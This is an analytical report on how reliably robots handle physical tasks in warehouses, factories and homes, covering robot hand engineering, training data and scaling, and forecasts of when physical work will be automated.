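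Amazon's goal is for Vulcan robots to stow 80% of items, not all of them. According to RetailWire, project leader Aaron Parness said that a robot required to do all the stowing and picking "would never happen".

The deployment was also small for a company of Amazon's size. Leonida (2025) reports in *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that the trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30. If all 30 stowed at the March rate for 20 hours a day, they would stow about 49 million items a year, compared with the more than 14 billion that Amazon's workers stow by hand.

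### What 99% means over a shift

Vulcan's simplest kind of stow takes about 11 seconds. A robot that attempts one operation every ten seconds makes 2,880 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99% of the time, about 29 attempts fail, and at 99.9%, about three do. At Vulcan's measured defect rate, 139 would fail.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each failure. When Vulcan fails to insert an item but keeps hold of it, it loses less than 20 seconds. Dropping or damaging an item is more serious. At the measured rates, a robot that stows 224 items an hour would drop about ten an hour and damage about 13 in a 20-hour day. Hudson and colleagues say the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very rare.

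In long tasks, where one failed step can ruin the whole task, even a 99% success rate per step is too low. A robot with that rate completes 50 steps in a row only about 61% of the time, and would need 99.8% per step to finish 90% of the time.

If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same 99% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time. The robot then completes all 50 steps in 99.5% of attempts. A robot that is good at noticing and correcting its mistakes can therefore be much more useful than one that makes slightly fewer of them.

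### Napkins and towels

DYNA Robotics, which makes robots for repetitive work in service businesses, trained its policy to recover from mistakes such as pulling two napkins off the stack at once. At first its robot often needed human help. It later ran for eight hours without help, and then for more than 24, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025).

In DYNA's 24-hour run, a pair of robot arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports that they folded more than 850 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five failures. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the total as more than 700 and says that DYNA measured the results in an internal test and reported no human intervention.

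The comparison with human speed seems too favorable to the robot. Folding 850 napkins in 24 hours means one every 102 seconds, and the comparison implies that a person working at full speed would take about a minute for each. Someone who folds napkins for a living is probably faster.

DYNA's commercial work is stronger evidence than the test. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten Monster Laundry clients, and that 99% passed a quality check, which implies that about 2,000 failed. The pass rate measures only the quality of finished towels, so it doesn't show how often staff had to free a jammed towel or restart a robot. heise online reports that DYNA's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses.

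Towels and napkins are easier for robots to fold because they are flat, rectangular and similar to one another. On more varied laundry, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. A T-shirt that starts inside out takes its robot about 20 times as long as it takes a person. These difficulties kept general laundry folding in the laboratory while towel folding became a business.

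### Factories and parcel lines

In February, the main evidence on package sorting was an uncut, hour-long video from Figure. Its humanoid turned parcels so a scanner could read their barcodes, and flattened creased plastic packages. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

Figure later livestreamed its robots sorting small packages for more than 24 hours without human control, according to Fox News. Three robots appeared in the livestream, so its length doesn't show how long any one of them can work. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) puts the company's longest autonomous logistics run at 200 hours.

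The livestream also showed mistakes. The roboticist Ayanna Howard saw packages placed with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the conveyor, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She also said the robots were doing only a small part of a package sorter's job. A long run is good evidence of endurance, but it is little evidence of accuracy without a count of errors.

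Figure has since signed a contract to sort and pack goods at a warehouse in Reno, Nevada, for Catalyst Brands, which owns the JCPenney stores. Fox News' *Are humanoid robots now coming for retail jobs?* reports that the companies haven't disclosed the number of robots or the exact start date, and that one investor, Brookfield, has a stake in both. In November the logistics company GXO announced a plan for up to 1,000 humanoids from Apptronik over four years. The plan depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). These agreements bring package handling close to the pilot stage but don't yet provide a record of the robots' work.

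Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a 2025 deployment at a car factory, where the company's humanoid put sheet-metal parts on a fixture for other robots to weld. The humanoid loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. It had to place parts to within 5 millimetres, and Figure's targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, all three parts in place in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift.

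Figure doesn't say how often the robot met these targets. Its totals imply about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so this average doesn't show whether it kept pace.

A customer can describe a robot deployment more modestly than the supplier does. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a Figure robot had practised only outside working hours until March, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited task during production.

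Figure's robots had finished this work before Habowski said in spring 2026 that no robot hands were doing routine work. A newer model then arrived to pick varied parts, put them in order and pull a heavy cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) gives no success rate for these tasks. Torka, speaking for BMW, says in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that development is still under way at both companies.

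The most impressive factory claim comes from CATL, a Chinese battery maker, which says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. If the figure is right, the robots are doing a task in production that is still difficult for most robots in a laboratory. But the figure is CATL's own, and its value depends on whether the robots detect their failures, because an undetected loose connector could cost much more than one the robot pushes in again.

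Other companies have robots at work but publish less about their performance. Skild AI's software runs on hundreds of robots in factories, data centres and logistics sites, including a factory in Houston that makes Nvidia's AI hardware, according to The Next Web's *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (2026). Skild AI's president, Abhinav Gupta, says that humanoid hardware is not ready for deployment. Understanding AI found that a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot says its newer robots are twice as fast.

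### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure also ran one of the best tests so far of whether household skills transfer to new homes. In September 2026 it published results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had never collected data. Its humanoid tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It worked with the furniture already there and with toys, towels and bedding that were not in its task training.

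Figure set the rules beforehand, according to Infobae. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a minute for each. It had three minutes to fold each towel, and the corners had to line up to within about an inch. To make the bed, it had to put the pillows in place and pull the duvet up smoothly. Partly finished tasks counted as failures, as did any attempts in which a person stepped in for safety. For each task, the company used the same version of its policy in every home.

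Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A policy with the same task training, but without training on Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, completed about 9%. Training on the recordings therefore made a large difference, much as training on other robot tasks did for Physical Intelligence.

Because the rules gave no partial credit, the robot was more reliable on individual steps than its 56% success rate suggests. If it tidied all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, for example, it would handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time. A 56% success rate is still far too low for a household to rely on. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot costing around $20,000 could find a large market if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. A home robot would also have to cope with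 children, pets and hot appliances, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out.

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that customers can buy NEO, 1X's home robot, for $20,000 or rent it for $499 a month, and can schedule help from remote operators. US deliveries were due to start in 2026. Families with young children can't join 1X's testing programme, according to Understanding AI.

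Robots have already needed remote help in simpler settings. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but said many unusual situations required teleoperation. For NEO, minutes of human help per hour of housework would be more informative than the number of homes it is in.

### Why a slow robot can pay

Most robots in Rivière and Denain's survey take three to ten times as long as a person, but longer working hours make up for much of the difference. At 60% of human speed, DYNA's robot would do as much in a 16-hour day as a person does in 9.6 hours.

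The amount of human help matters more. Suppose a person does an operation in ten seconds and a robot takes 40. In 20 hours the robot does 1,800 operations, which would have taken the person five hours. Suppose also that an employee needs two minutes to fix each failure. If the robot succeeds 99% of the time, its 18 failures take 36 minutes to fix, and it still saves about 4.4 hours of labour. If it succeeds 90% of the time, its 180 failures take six hours to fix, which is more work than the robot saves.

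In general, the robot saves labour only if

*f* < *t* / *c*

where *f* is the share of operations that fail, *t* is the time a person needs for one operation and *c* is the time a person needs to correct a failure. In this example the limit is 10/120, or about 8%. The robot's speed isn't in the formula, because a robot that works half as fast also fails half as often per hour.

Speed matters when the owner has to recover the robot's cost. If labour costs $25 an hour, saving 4.4 hours a day is worth about $40,000 a year, which has to cover the robot, its installation and its maintenance. A robot twice as fast with the same success rate would save twice as much.

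The calculation also assumes that the employee can do other work between failures. If someone has to stand beside one robot all day, there is no saving. In Vulcan's design, one person feeds three robots, which together stow about 672 items for each hour the person spends feeding them, compared with 243 an hour for someone stowing by hand. The actual advantage is smaller, because other staff have to maintain the robots and pick up what they drop.

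A robot's speed matters more in some jobs than in others. At BMW, the welding robots needed a new set of parts every 84 seconds. In a kitchen, an egg overcooks if the robot is too slow. But a household robot that folds towels while its owner is at work can take five times as long as a person without inconveniencing anyone.

### Deployment ahead of dexterity, and behind it

A company can also make the job easier for the robot. Amazon turns each item before the arm takes it, and DYNA's clients send it towels instead of mixed laundry. Market Business News reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved its 5G coverage for the Figure pilot. Galbot needs about five minutes of training for each new product in its pharmacy warehouse, which is practical for a business with a known stock list but not for a home.

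The number of robots at work can therefore grow faster than their dexterity. About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, few of them autonomous. Understanding AI reports that companies now assign humanoids to jobs that vary too much for traditional machines but not too much for current control policies. A rise in the number of working robots may only mean that companies have found more such jobs.

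Deployment can also lag behind dexterity. A robot that puts earphones in their case has a delicate touch, but no factory will pay for it if a purpose-built machine does the same job faster. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers because they could fall on someone, and more dexterous hands wouldn't remove that risk. Rivière and Denain also describe the view that factories have already given most repetitive handwork to specialised machines, which would leave few jobs for a more dexterous robot. The opposing view is that small workshops can't afford a custom assembly line and would buy a robot that could switch between jobs. DYNA's ten laundry clients fit the second view, but they needed the robot only to fold towels.

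## Engineering evidence on touch, strength, durability and data

Most commercially deployed robots do jobs that people have simplified for them. Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that more training of the present kind won't change that, because human skill depends on touch and companies train humanoids mainly on video. Brooks built humanoids at MIT and later sold thousands of upper-body humanoid robots to factories. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

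### Brooks's argument

Neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data, with little help from theories about how people do these things. Humanoid companies reason by analogy that a network trained on enough recordings of hands at work should learn to use hands.

Brooks replies that in each of these cases engineers had prepared the data first. Speech software cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. The image networks of the 2010s had a built-in structure, modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, that let them recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words. People had long known how to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing,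 but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it back, so nobody knows which parts of the signal a network would need.

The history doesn't quite prove the point, because newer image networks called vision transformers have much less of that structure built in and do at least as well with enough data. A poor way of representing touch might therefore slow learning without preventing it.

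The physiology is better established. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, according to research by the physiologist Roland Johansson that Brooks cites. About 1,000 of them are in each fingertip, so the five fingertips hold nearly a third of the total. Some receptors respond to steady pressure and others to changes in it. Merkel cells detect gentle indentation, which reveals an object's shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure length and tension.

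In a video from Johansson's laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still feel forces in the rest of her hand. This is one person doing one task, and she has always relied on the sense she has just lost. A robot that never had touch might learn better ways to manage without it. She also still lights the match, so the numbness mostly slows her down.

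Brooks also objects to what robots learn. A policy usually maps current sensor readings directly to a movement, whereas he thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This criticism applies less to policies with memory, such as the one OpenAI used to turn a Rubik's Cube.

### Has Brooks changed his mind?

Brooks stood by both complaints in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He conceded that a third, about whether learning is the right approach at all, might not hold up. He also allowed that training on images alone might be enough for suction cups, because the suction and soft plastic hold the object once the robot has chosen where to place the cup. He expects specialised tools like these to be more useful than copies of the human hand.

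Two posts from the summer of 2026 don't revise the argument. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* leaves Brooks's old forecast for dexterous hands unchanged, and *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* is about how slowly new technology spreads.

None of these posts endorses Eka Robotics, a company that trains robots to grip using force sensors as well as cameras. The closest Brooks comes is praising an earlier device from the MIT laboratory of Pulkit Agrawal, who co-founded Eka. The device is a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the resistance at the joints, while the robot hand's touch sensors record the contact. Brooks called this a step beyond purely visual data, though a long way from capturing everything a person feels.

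Eka instead trains by reinforcement learning in simulation, which answers Brooks's complaint about missing force data but not the one about mapping readings straight to movements. Praise for the glove therefore isn't support for Eka. Eka's success wouldn't refute Brooks either, because he mainly criticizes robots that learn from vision alone.

### Robots that rely on cameras

Physical Intelligence is the main test of the view that robots can do without touch. According to Sacra's *physical intelligence*, the company's models work from camera images and are meant to run on different manufacturers' robots. That goal is a practical reason to leave out touch, because touch sensors differ from one hand to the next. Almost any robot can carry similar cameras, so a company can pool recordings from many machines.

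Academic researchers made the same choice. The "VLA" in Stanford's OpenVLA stands for vision, language and action. Its developer Moo Jin Kim told OPB, in *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025), that it was one step towards a ChatGPT for robots and that a lot of work remained.

Brooks chose two of Benjie Holson's challenges to show how far robots had to go, and they are a good test of the camera approach. One was cleaning peanut butter off the robot's hand, and the other involved a dress shirt. Three months later, Physical Intelligence had completed the peanut butter challenge without force sensors, but the shirt challenge remained unclaimed in Holson's later list. Sunday Robotics, which also relies on cameras, won the medal for rolling socks.

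These successes do not fully separate sight from touch, because Physical Intelligence's policy judged force from how the fingertips bent on camera. This works well for a gripper with two fingertips in plain view, but five fingers closing around an object hide their points of contact. Losing sight of the tool was also the most common cause of failure in Kedia and colleagues' experiment.

Teleoperation offers further evidence that cameras can compensate for limited touch sensing. Brooks notes that operators get at most a little crude force and touch feedback, yet RoboDojo's experts completed all the real-world tasks, including plugging in a charger. On those tasks, human judgment and eyesight made up for most of the missing touch. But an operator has handled plugs since childhood and knows what is happening when one catches on the edge of a socket, while a policy trained only on images has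 to infer this from how things look.

Figure and Tesla rely on recordings of people to train their robots. In 2025 Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up. Brooks doubted that such recordings could teach dexterity. Figure's test in 30 homes is a partial answer, since training on recordings of human behaviour greatly raised the success rate. But the tasks were chores such as folding towels, which Holson had pointed out a robot can do without a sense of touch. The result shows that recordings help with such chores, but it is little evidence about tasks that depend on touch, such as handling matches or needles.

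### Robots that feel

Several laboratories have built robot hands that work without vision. The hand in Columbia Engineering's *highly dexterous robot hand can operate in the dark* used only touch and its joint positions. Simulation compressed about a year of practice into a few hours, and the skill then transferred to the real hand. Scientific American describes another hand whose sensors detected only whether they were touching an object. Their readings over time contained enough information to reconstruct the object's whole shape.

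In 2024 the University of Bristol's *tactile robotic hands* presented a four-fingered hand with touch-sensitive fingertips that turned balls and toys while upside down. The university said nobody had done this before, but Chen and colleagues had used a depth camera to turn objects in a downward-facing hand two years earlier. Touch and vision can evidently each support this skill.

These hands also weaken the claim that robots have no touch data to learn from, because a simulator can generate it. But simulators generate crude touch data far more easily than detailed data. The sensors that registered only whether there was contact transferred well because the simulation didn't need to predict exact pressures. Lerrel Pinto of New York University told Scientific American that simulating high-resolution touch sensors was still an open problem. Training in simulation therefore could not have worked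 for a hand with thousands of realistic receptors.

Eka avoids most of this difficulty by measuring forces in the hand instead of imitating skin. *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal* (Woods, 2025) reports Agrawal's reasoning that people handle things by controlling force, while most robot programs specify positions. If a plug is half a millimetre off, a robot programmed only to reach a position will jam it against the socket, whereas one that controls force can press lightly and slide the plug until it drops in.

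*Eka Robotics raises $150M for robots that grip by feel* (Dina, 2026) reports Eka's claim that its robots pick 1,500 objects an hour, compared with about 600 for a person. If so, that is superhuman speed at a useful job. However, picking mostly takes a firm grip, and the speed figure doesn't show how often the robots drop things or how much of their speed comes from sensing force. Comparing the same robot's speed with its force sensors on and off would show how much they contribute.

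Atar and colleagues made nearly that comparison when they added touch and motor readings to their policy, which helped only with the clamp and the pliers. If each success rate comes from ten runs, the total benefit is four fewer failures in 20 runs. By chance alone, all four failures would occur in the runs without the added readings about 5% of the time, so the result suggests that touch helps with difficult tools. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the touch sensors from that of the motor readings, which are much cheaper to obtain.

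Zaki Hussein, whose company Touchlab makes electronic skin, told ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, that a stiff sensor changes the force it is meant to measure. Human skin deforms around an object, which spreads the pressure and helps a person judge how secure the grip is. A sensor that copies this has to be soft, but soft materials wear out, which makes better sensors hard to build. Touchlab's sensors have let a Shadow Robot hand hold a piece of ice without dropping it.

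A large collection of touch recordings would also be less useful than a similar collection of videos. An Oxford roboticist explains in Superinteressante's *A ciência do toque humano* that people constantly press, slide and adjust to find out what they are holding. The touch signal therefore depends on these movements and on the shape and softness of the skin. A video is watchable whichever camera filmed it, but pressures recorded on a human palm may be of little use to a robot with flat metal fingers.

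Engineers also have no science yet for determining what sensing a given object requires, according to Rich Walker, the director of Shadow Robot, in Smith's *Handle with care* (November 2026). Walker and Hussein both sell touch-sensitive hardware, so they benefit if people think it is important, but they have little to gain by admitting how poorly anyone understands it.

### Strength, size and where to put the motors

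A typical man in his thirties can squeeze with about 50 kilograms of force and a typical woman with about 30. The industry directory humanoid.guide lists the strength of a Shadow Robot hand as 4 kilograms. The figures may measure different things, since a hand can squeeze harder than the weight it can lift without slipping, but that wouldn't explain the whole gap. The Shadow hand and its forearm weigh 4.3 kilograms, compared with about 1.7 for the hand and forearm of a 75-kilogram person.

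Robot hands with motors in their fingers get weaker as they get smaller because an electric motor's turning force grows roughly with its volume. Halving every dimension of such a hand leaves each motor with an eighth of its volume and about an eighth of its turning force. The finger is also half as long, which doubles the force at its tip for a given turning force, so the fingertip presses about a quarter as hard. The Allegro Hand in Yin and colleagues' experiment is about twice human size and couldn't work tools that needed more than 10 newtons. By this rule, a human-sized copy would manage about 2.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 250 grams.

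The human body avoids the problem by keeping most of the muscles that close the fingers in the forearm and pulling the joints with tendons. Shadow Robot and 1X do the same with motors and cables. The fingers can then be slim and light, but the forearm becomes bulky, and cables rub, stretch and eventually need replacing.

*Robot Hands Are Getting Better* explains that the Chinese companies Wuji and Sharpa build motors small enough to fit inside the joints and make up for their weakness with more gearing. Raising a gear ratio from 10 to 100 multiplies the turning force by 10, ignoring friction, but it also multiplies the motor's apparent inertia by 100, because apparent inertia rises with the square of the ratio. With that much inertia, the motor barely gives way if the finger bumps into a table, and something may break. Wuji and Sharpa therefore program the motor to yield when something pushes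 the finger, while 1X's lightly geared motors yield by themselves.

Another solution is to use fewer motors, which makes a hand cheaper, lighter and smaller, and leaves fewer parts to fail. Suppose each motor has a 99% chance of lasting a year and the hand needs all of them. A hand with 20 motors then has an 82% chance of lasting the year, one with 13 has an 88% chance, and a gripper with a single motor has a 99% chance. Boston Dynamics gains benefits like these by leaving the little finger off Atlas's hand, but the hand loses some ability in tasks where people use that finger, such as holding a heavy hammer.

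### How long hands last and what they cost

In *Get a grip* (Capital Business, 2026), a robot maker says that laboratories and start-ups have very good touch sensors but say they last six months, whereas industry wants a robot to work for ten years. At that rate, a factory would have to replace the sensors about 20 times over the robot's life. Each new set may also give slightly different readings, which could make a policy trained on the old set perform worse.

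The table compares the human hand with five robot hands. A dash means the sources named in this and earlier sections give no figure.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Location of motors or muscles | Touch | Strength | Life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | Mostly the forearm | About 17,000 receptors | 30–50 kg squeeze | Decades, with self-repair | – |
| Shadow Robot | 20 | Forearm | Touch or force sensors | 4 kg | – | More than $100,000 |
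| Wuji | 4 per finger | Finger joints | Sensors that turn pressure into electric charge | – | – | $12,000 |
| 1X | 22, plus 3 in the wrist | Forearm | Pressure and sideways force | – | – | Part of a $20,000 robot |
| Honda | – | – | – | Lifts 5 kg | More than 450,000 cycles completed | – |
| Eka | – | – | Force sensors | – | Rated for 5 million cycles | Under $1,000 for the hardware |

Two Wuji hands cost more than 1X's entire home robot, while a simple industrial gripper costs from a few hundred dollars to several thousand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of gripper. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers with the strength and lifetime that industry needs.

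A robot hand's price and lifespan matter most in combination. If one pick uses up one cycle, Eka's hand would reach 5 million cycles in about 3,300 hours at the company's claimed speed. That is less than six months of 20-hour days, no better than the laboratory sensors. But a $1,000 hand that lasts for 5 million picks costs 0.02 cents per pick, while a person who earns $25 an hour and makes 600 picks an hour costs about 4 cents per pick. A warehouse could therefore replace the hand twice a year at little expense. According to Dina, Eka is aiming for 20 million cycles, the level of standard industrial arms.

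A $12,000 hand that lasted for 5 million picks would also be affordable, at about a quarter of a cent per pick. Honda reports that its hand has completed 450,000 cycles so far, and it may last much longer. If a $12,000 hand wore out after that many picks, it would cost 2.7 cents per pick, which would use up most of the saving on labour before the owner had paid for the rest of the robot. A published lifetime would therefore be more useful to buyers of fingered hands than another degree of freedom.

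### How much data robots have

Walker points out that computer vision had an enormous supply of video from YouTube, while no similar source exists for contact data. Robot companies have had to make their own recordings. In November 2025, Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, the largest collection announced that year.

Whether Generalist's recordings amount to a lot of data depends on how one counts. The blog Live in the Future estimates that GPT-4 was trained on 10 to 15 trillion tokens, the words and word parts that language models read. If a robot gets 20 commands a second and each counts as one token, Generalist's recordings contain about 19 billion tokens, at least 500 times fewer. But if the robot has three cameras and each image counts as 250 tokens, the total is close to 15 trillion, similar to GPT-4's. Neither count is obviously right. Successive images are nearly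 identical, so counting them all in full overstates how much a model can learn from them.

By the age of 20, someone who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than half of Generalist's total. A shortage of hours alone therefore doesn't explain why robots are less dexterous than people. Either their learning methods extract much less from each hour, or the recordings leave out something important, which Brooks would say is touch. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

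### Does more data reliably help?

In language models, prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a power law as the amount of data grows:

*e* = *c* / *D*^*α*

where *e* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *c* and *α* are constants found by experiment. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error. Generalist reported in 2025 that its robot models followed a curve of this kind when predicting the next movement. Genesis AI's simulated tests, in which models with more data coped better with unfamiliar conditions, point the same way.

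Physical Intelligence and Figure have also found that broad training helps a great deal. But their experiments only compared models with and without it, so they are better evidence that experience with other tasks is useful than that doubling that experience would bring a predictable gain.

A steady fall in prediction error also doesn't guarantee that robots will finish more tasks. A policy whose movements are off by 2 millimetres on average may be accurate enough to fold towels but not to put a key into a lock. Even if failures did follow the curve above, with *α* at 0.3, cutting them from 48% (Physical Intelligence's average on Holson's tasks) to 1% would take about 400,000 times as much data. Companies therefore need both more recordings and something that improves the exponent, such as better sensing or practice on the robot.

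Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, shows how hard the gains are to predict. According to Live in the Future, it learned to use an air fryer from two loosely related pieces of training data and web data, then cooked food while a person coached it through the steps. Supporters of scaling hope models will combine fragments like this, because nobody can record training data for every appliance. But Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, said it was very hard to tell where the model's knowledge came from or where it would fail.

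The RoboDojo results weaken the case that robots mainly need more robot data. π0.5 had been trained on data from many other robots, yet it did far worse when the scene changed. HexaShell, which used a general model not trained to control robots, beat the operators' score in simulation.

Tasks that depend on contact have improved least under either approach. Neither the leading policy on RoboDojo's real robots in November nor the stand-alone programs written by Wang and colleagues' AI agents could insert a plug. A lack of touch sensing may explain these failures, although RoboDojo's operators managed with very little touch feedback. A direct test would train the same model on the same plug with and without force readings, then repeat the comparison with ten times the data. If the gap closed with more data, the result would support Physical Intelligence's reliance on cameras. If the gap remained,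 Brooks would have much stronger evidence for the importance of touch than the demonstration with numbed fingertips and matches.

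## Forecasts that turn milestones into dates for physical automation

An experiment could settle whether a robot needs touch to insert a plug. It would not tell anyone when robots will wire houses, because years can pass between a robot's first success at a skill and its wide use. A forecast of physical automation has to cover six stages:

1. A robot performs the skill once.
2. It performs the skill reliably, hour after hour.
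3. The skill transfers to new objects and places.
4. The robot becomes cheaper than the labour it saves, counting repairs and human help.
5. Factories build enough robots.
6. Customers buy them and change how they work.

### How skipping a stage moves the date

As an invented example, suppose a robot makes a hotel bed for the first time at the start of 2027, and the later stages take the times listed in the table.

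| Stage | Years it takes | Date it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one bed | – | 2027 |
| Makes 99% of beds properly, for whole shifts | 2 | 2029 |
| Does so in hotels it has never seen | 3 | 2032 |
| Costs less than the labour it saves | 2 | 2034 |
| Factories build enough robots for half of all hotels | 3 | 2037 |
| Half of all hotels use them | 5 | 2042 |

A forecaster who leaves out transfer gets 2039 instead of 2042. One who counts only the time it takes to build the robots after the first bed gets 2030, 12 years too early. Stages can overlap, so a maker that built its factories while it was still cutting the price might save two years. Stages can also run late, and if each of the five later ones has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 33%.

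Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. In August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks concludes from cases like self-driving cars that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to work reliably in a laboratory, and that software often takes another 20 to spread and hardware longer. He also concludes that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of wide use.

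Brooks chose these examples, and some hardware has spread faster. Brooks admits not foreseeing how quickly SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. But Falcon 9 had already been reliable for years when that growth began, so it is a precedent only for the last two stages.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each time asking about a few physical tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives answers from the 2016 survey in a form that can now be checked against what happened. The table shows the median probability respondents gave to each task.

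| Task | By 2017 | By 2021 | By 2026 | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5% | 50% | 80% | 17 |
| Assemble LEGO | 10% | 30% | 60% | 17 |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | 5% | 50% | 90% | 25 |

The ten-year forecast period has ended. The laundry milestone requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee. Robots now fold towels commercially and fold T-shirts well in laboratories, but they are still too slow and unreliable on varied clothes to meet that standard. Someone who took the milestone to mean folding a shirt at any speed would count the forecast as correct.

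The forecast for furniture assembly did worse. It had the highest probability of the three, but in February 2026 Epoch AI still placed furniture assembly in early research. The LEGO milestone requires a robot with general-purpose hardware to build any set from its instructions. That takes a similar mix of reading instructions, aligning parts and pressing them together, so robots have probably not reached it either.

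If the three tasks were independent, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 90% would all miss about once in 125 times. They aren't independent, because one missing ability, such as reliable finger control, could delay all three. The groups were also small, and individual answers on laundry by 2026 ranged from 10% to 100%. The misses are therefore decent evidence that AI researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about robot hands, but they give little indication of how far to correct their forecasts today.

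Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds and three had earlier ones. For laundry, the average answers in 2016 imply a 50% chance by about 2022. In 2023, respondents still put that point in the future, though within ten years. Laundry and LEGO were among the tasks whose dates moved earlier the most between 2022 and 2023, a year in which ChatGPT came out and robots changed much less.

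Wiring a new house, which the survey first included in 2023, was one of six tasks out of 39 that respondents did not expect within ten years. Respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for three of the four jobs in the survey (surgeon, shop assistant and lorry driver) and an earlier date for the fourth, AI researcher.

Two broader questions cover all human work, including manual work. The first is when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second is when machines could do the same for every occupation.

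| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The wording of the questions clearly affects the dates, enough to make them a poor basis for planning. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of automating "every task" 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

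The survey has two further weaknesses as evidence about robots. First, it recruited people who had published at six AI venues, none of which specialises in robotics. Second, a task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The forecast date therefore comes before the first of the six stages, and nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done if it had tried.

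### Forecasting questions

Forecasting sites let anyone answer a question with fixed rules and then combine the answers. The best-known question about general AI is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

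When about 1,500 people had answered, the median date was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability after 2038. By 26 February 2026 the median had slipped to April 2033, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the question's page. The next copy, from 15 March, shows September 2032. A seven-month shift in under three weeks suggests that forecasters were reacting to news about AI in general, since robots can't have improved that much in the time.

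Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same rules, gives an expected date of mid-2036. That date is an average, which a few bets on the distant future pull later than a median, so the two sites' forecasts may be closer than they appear.

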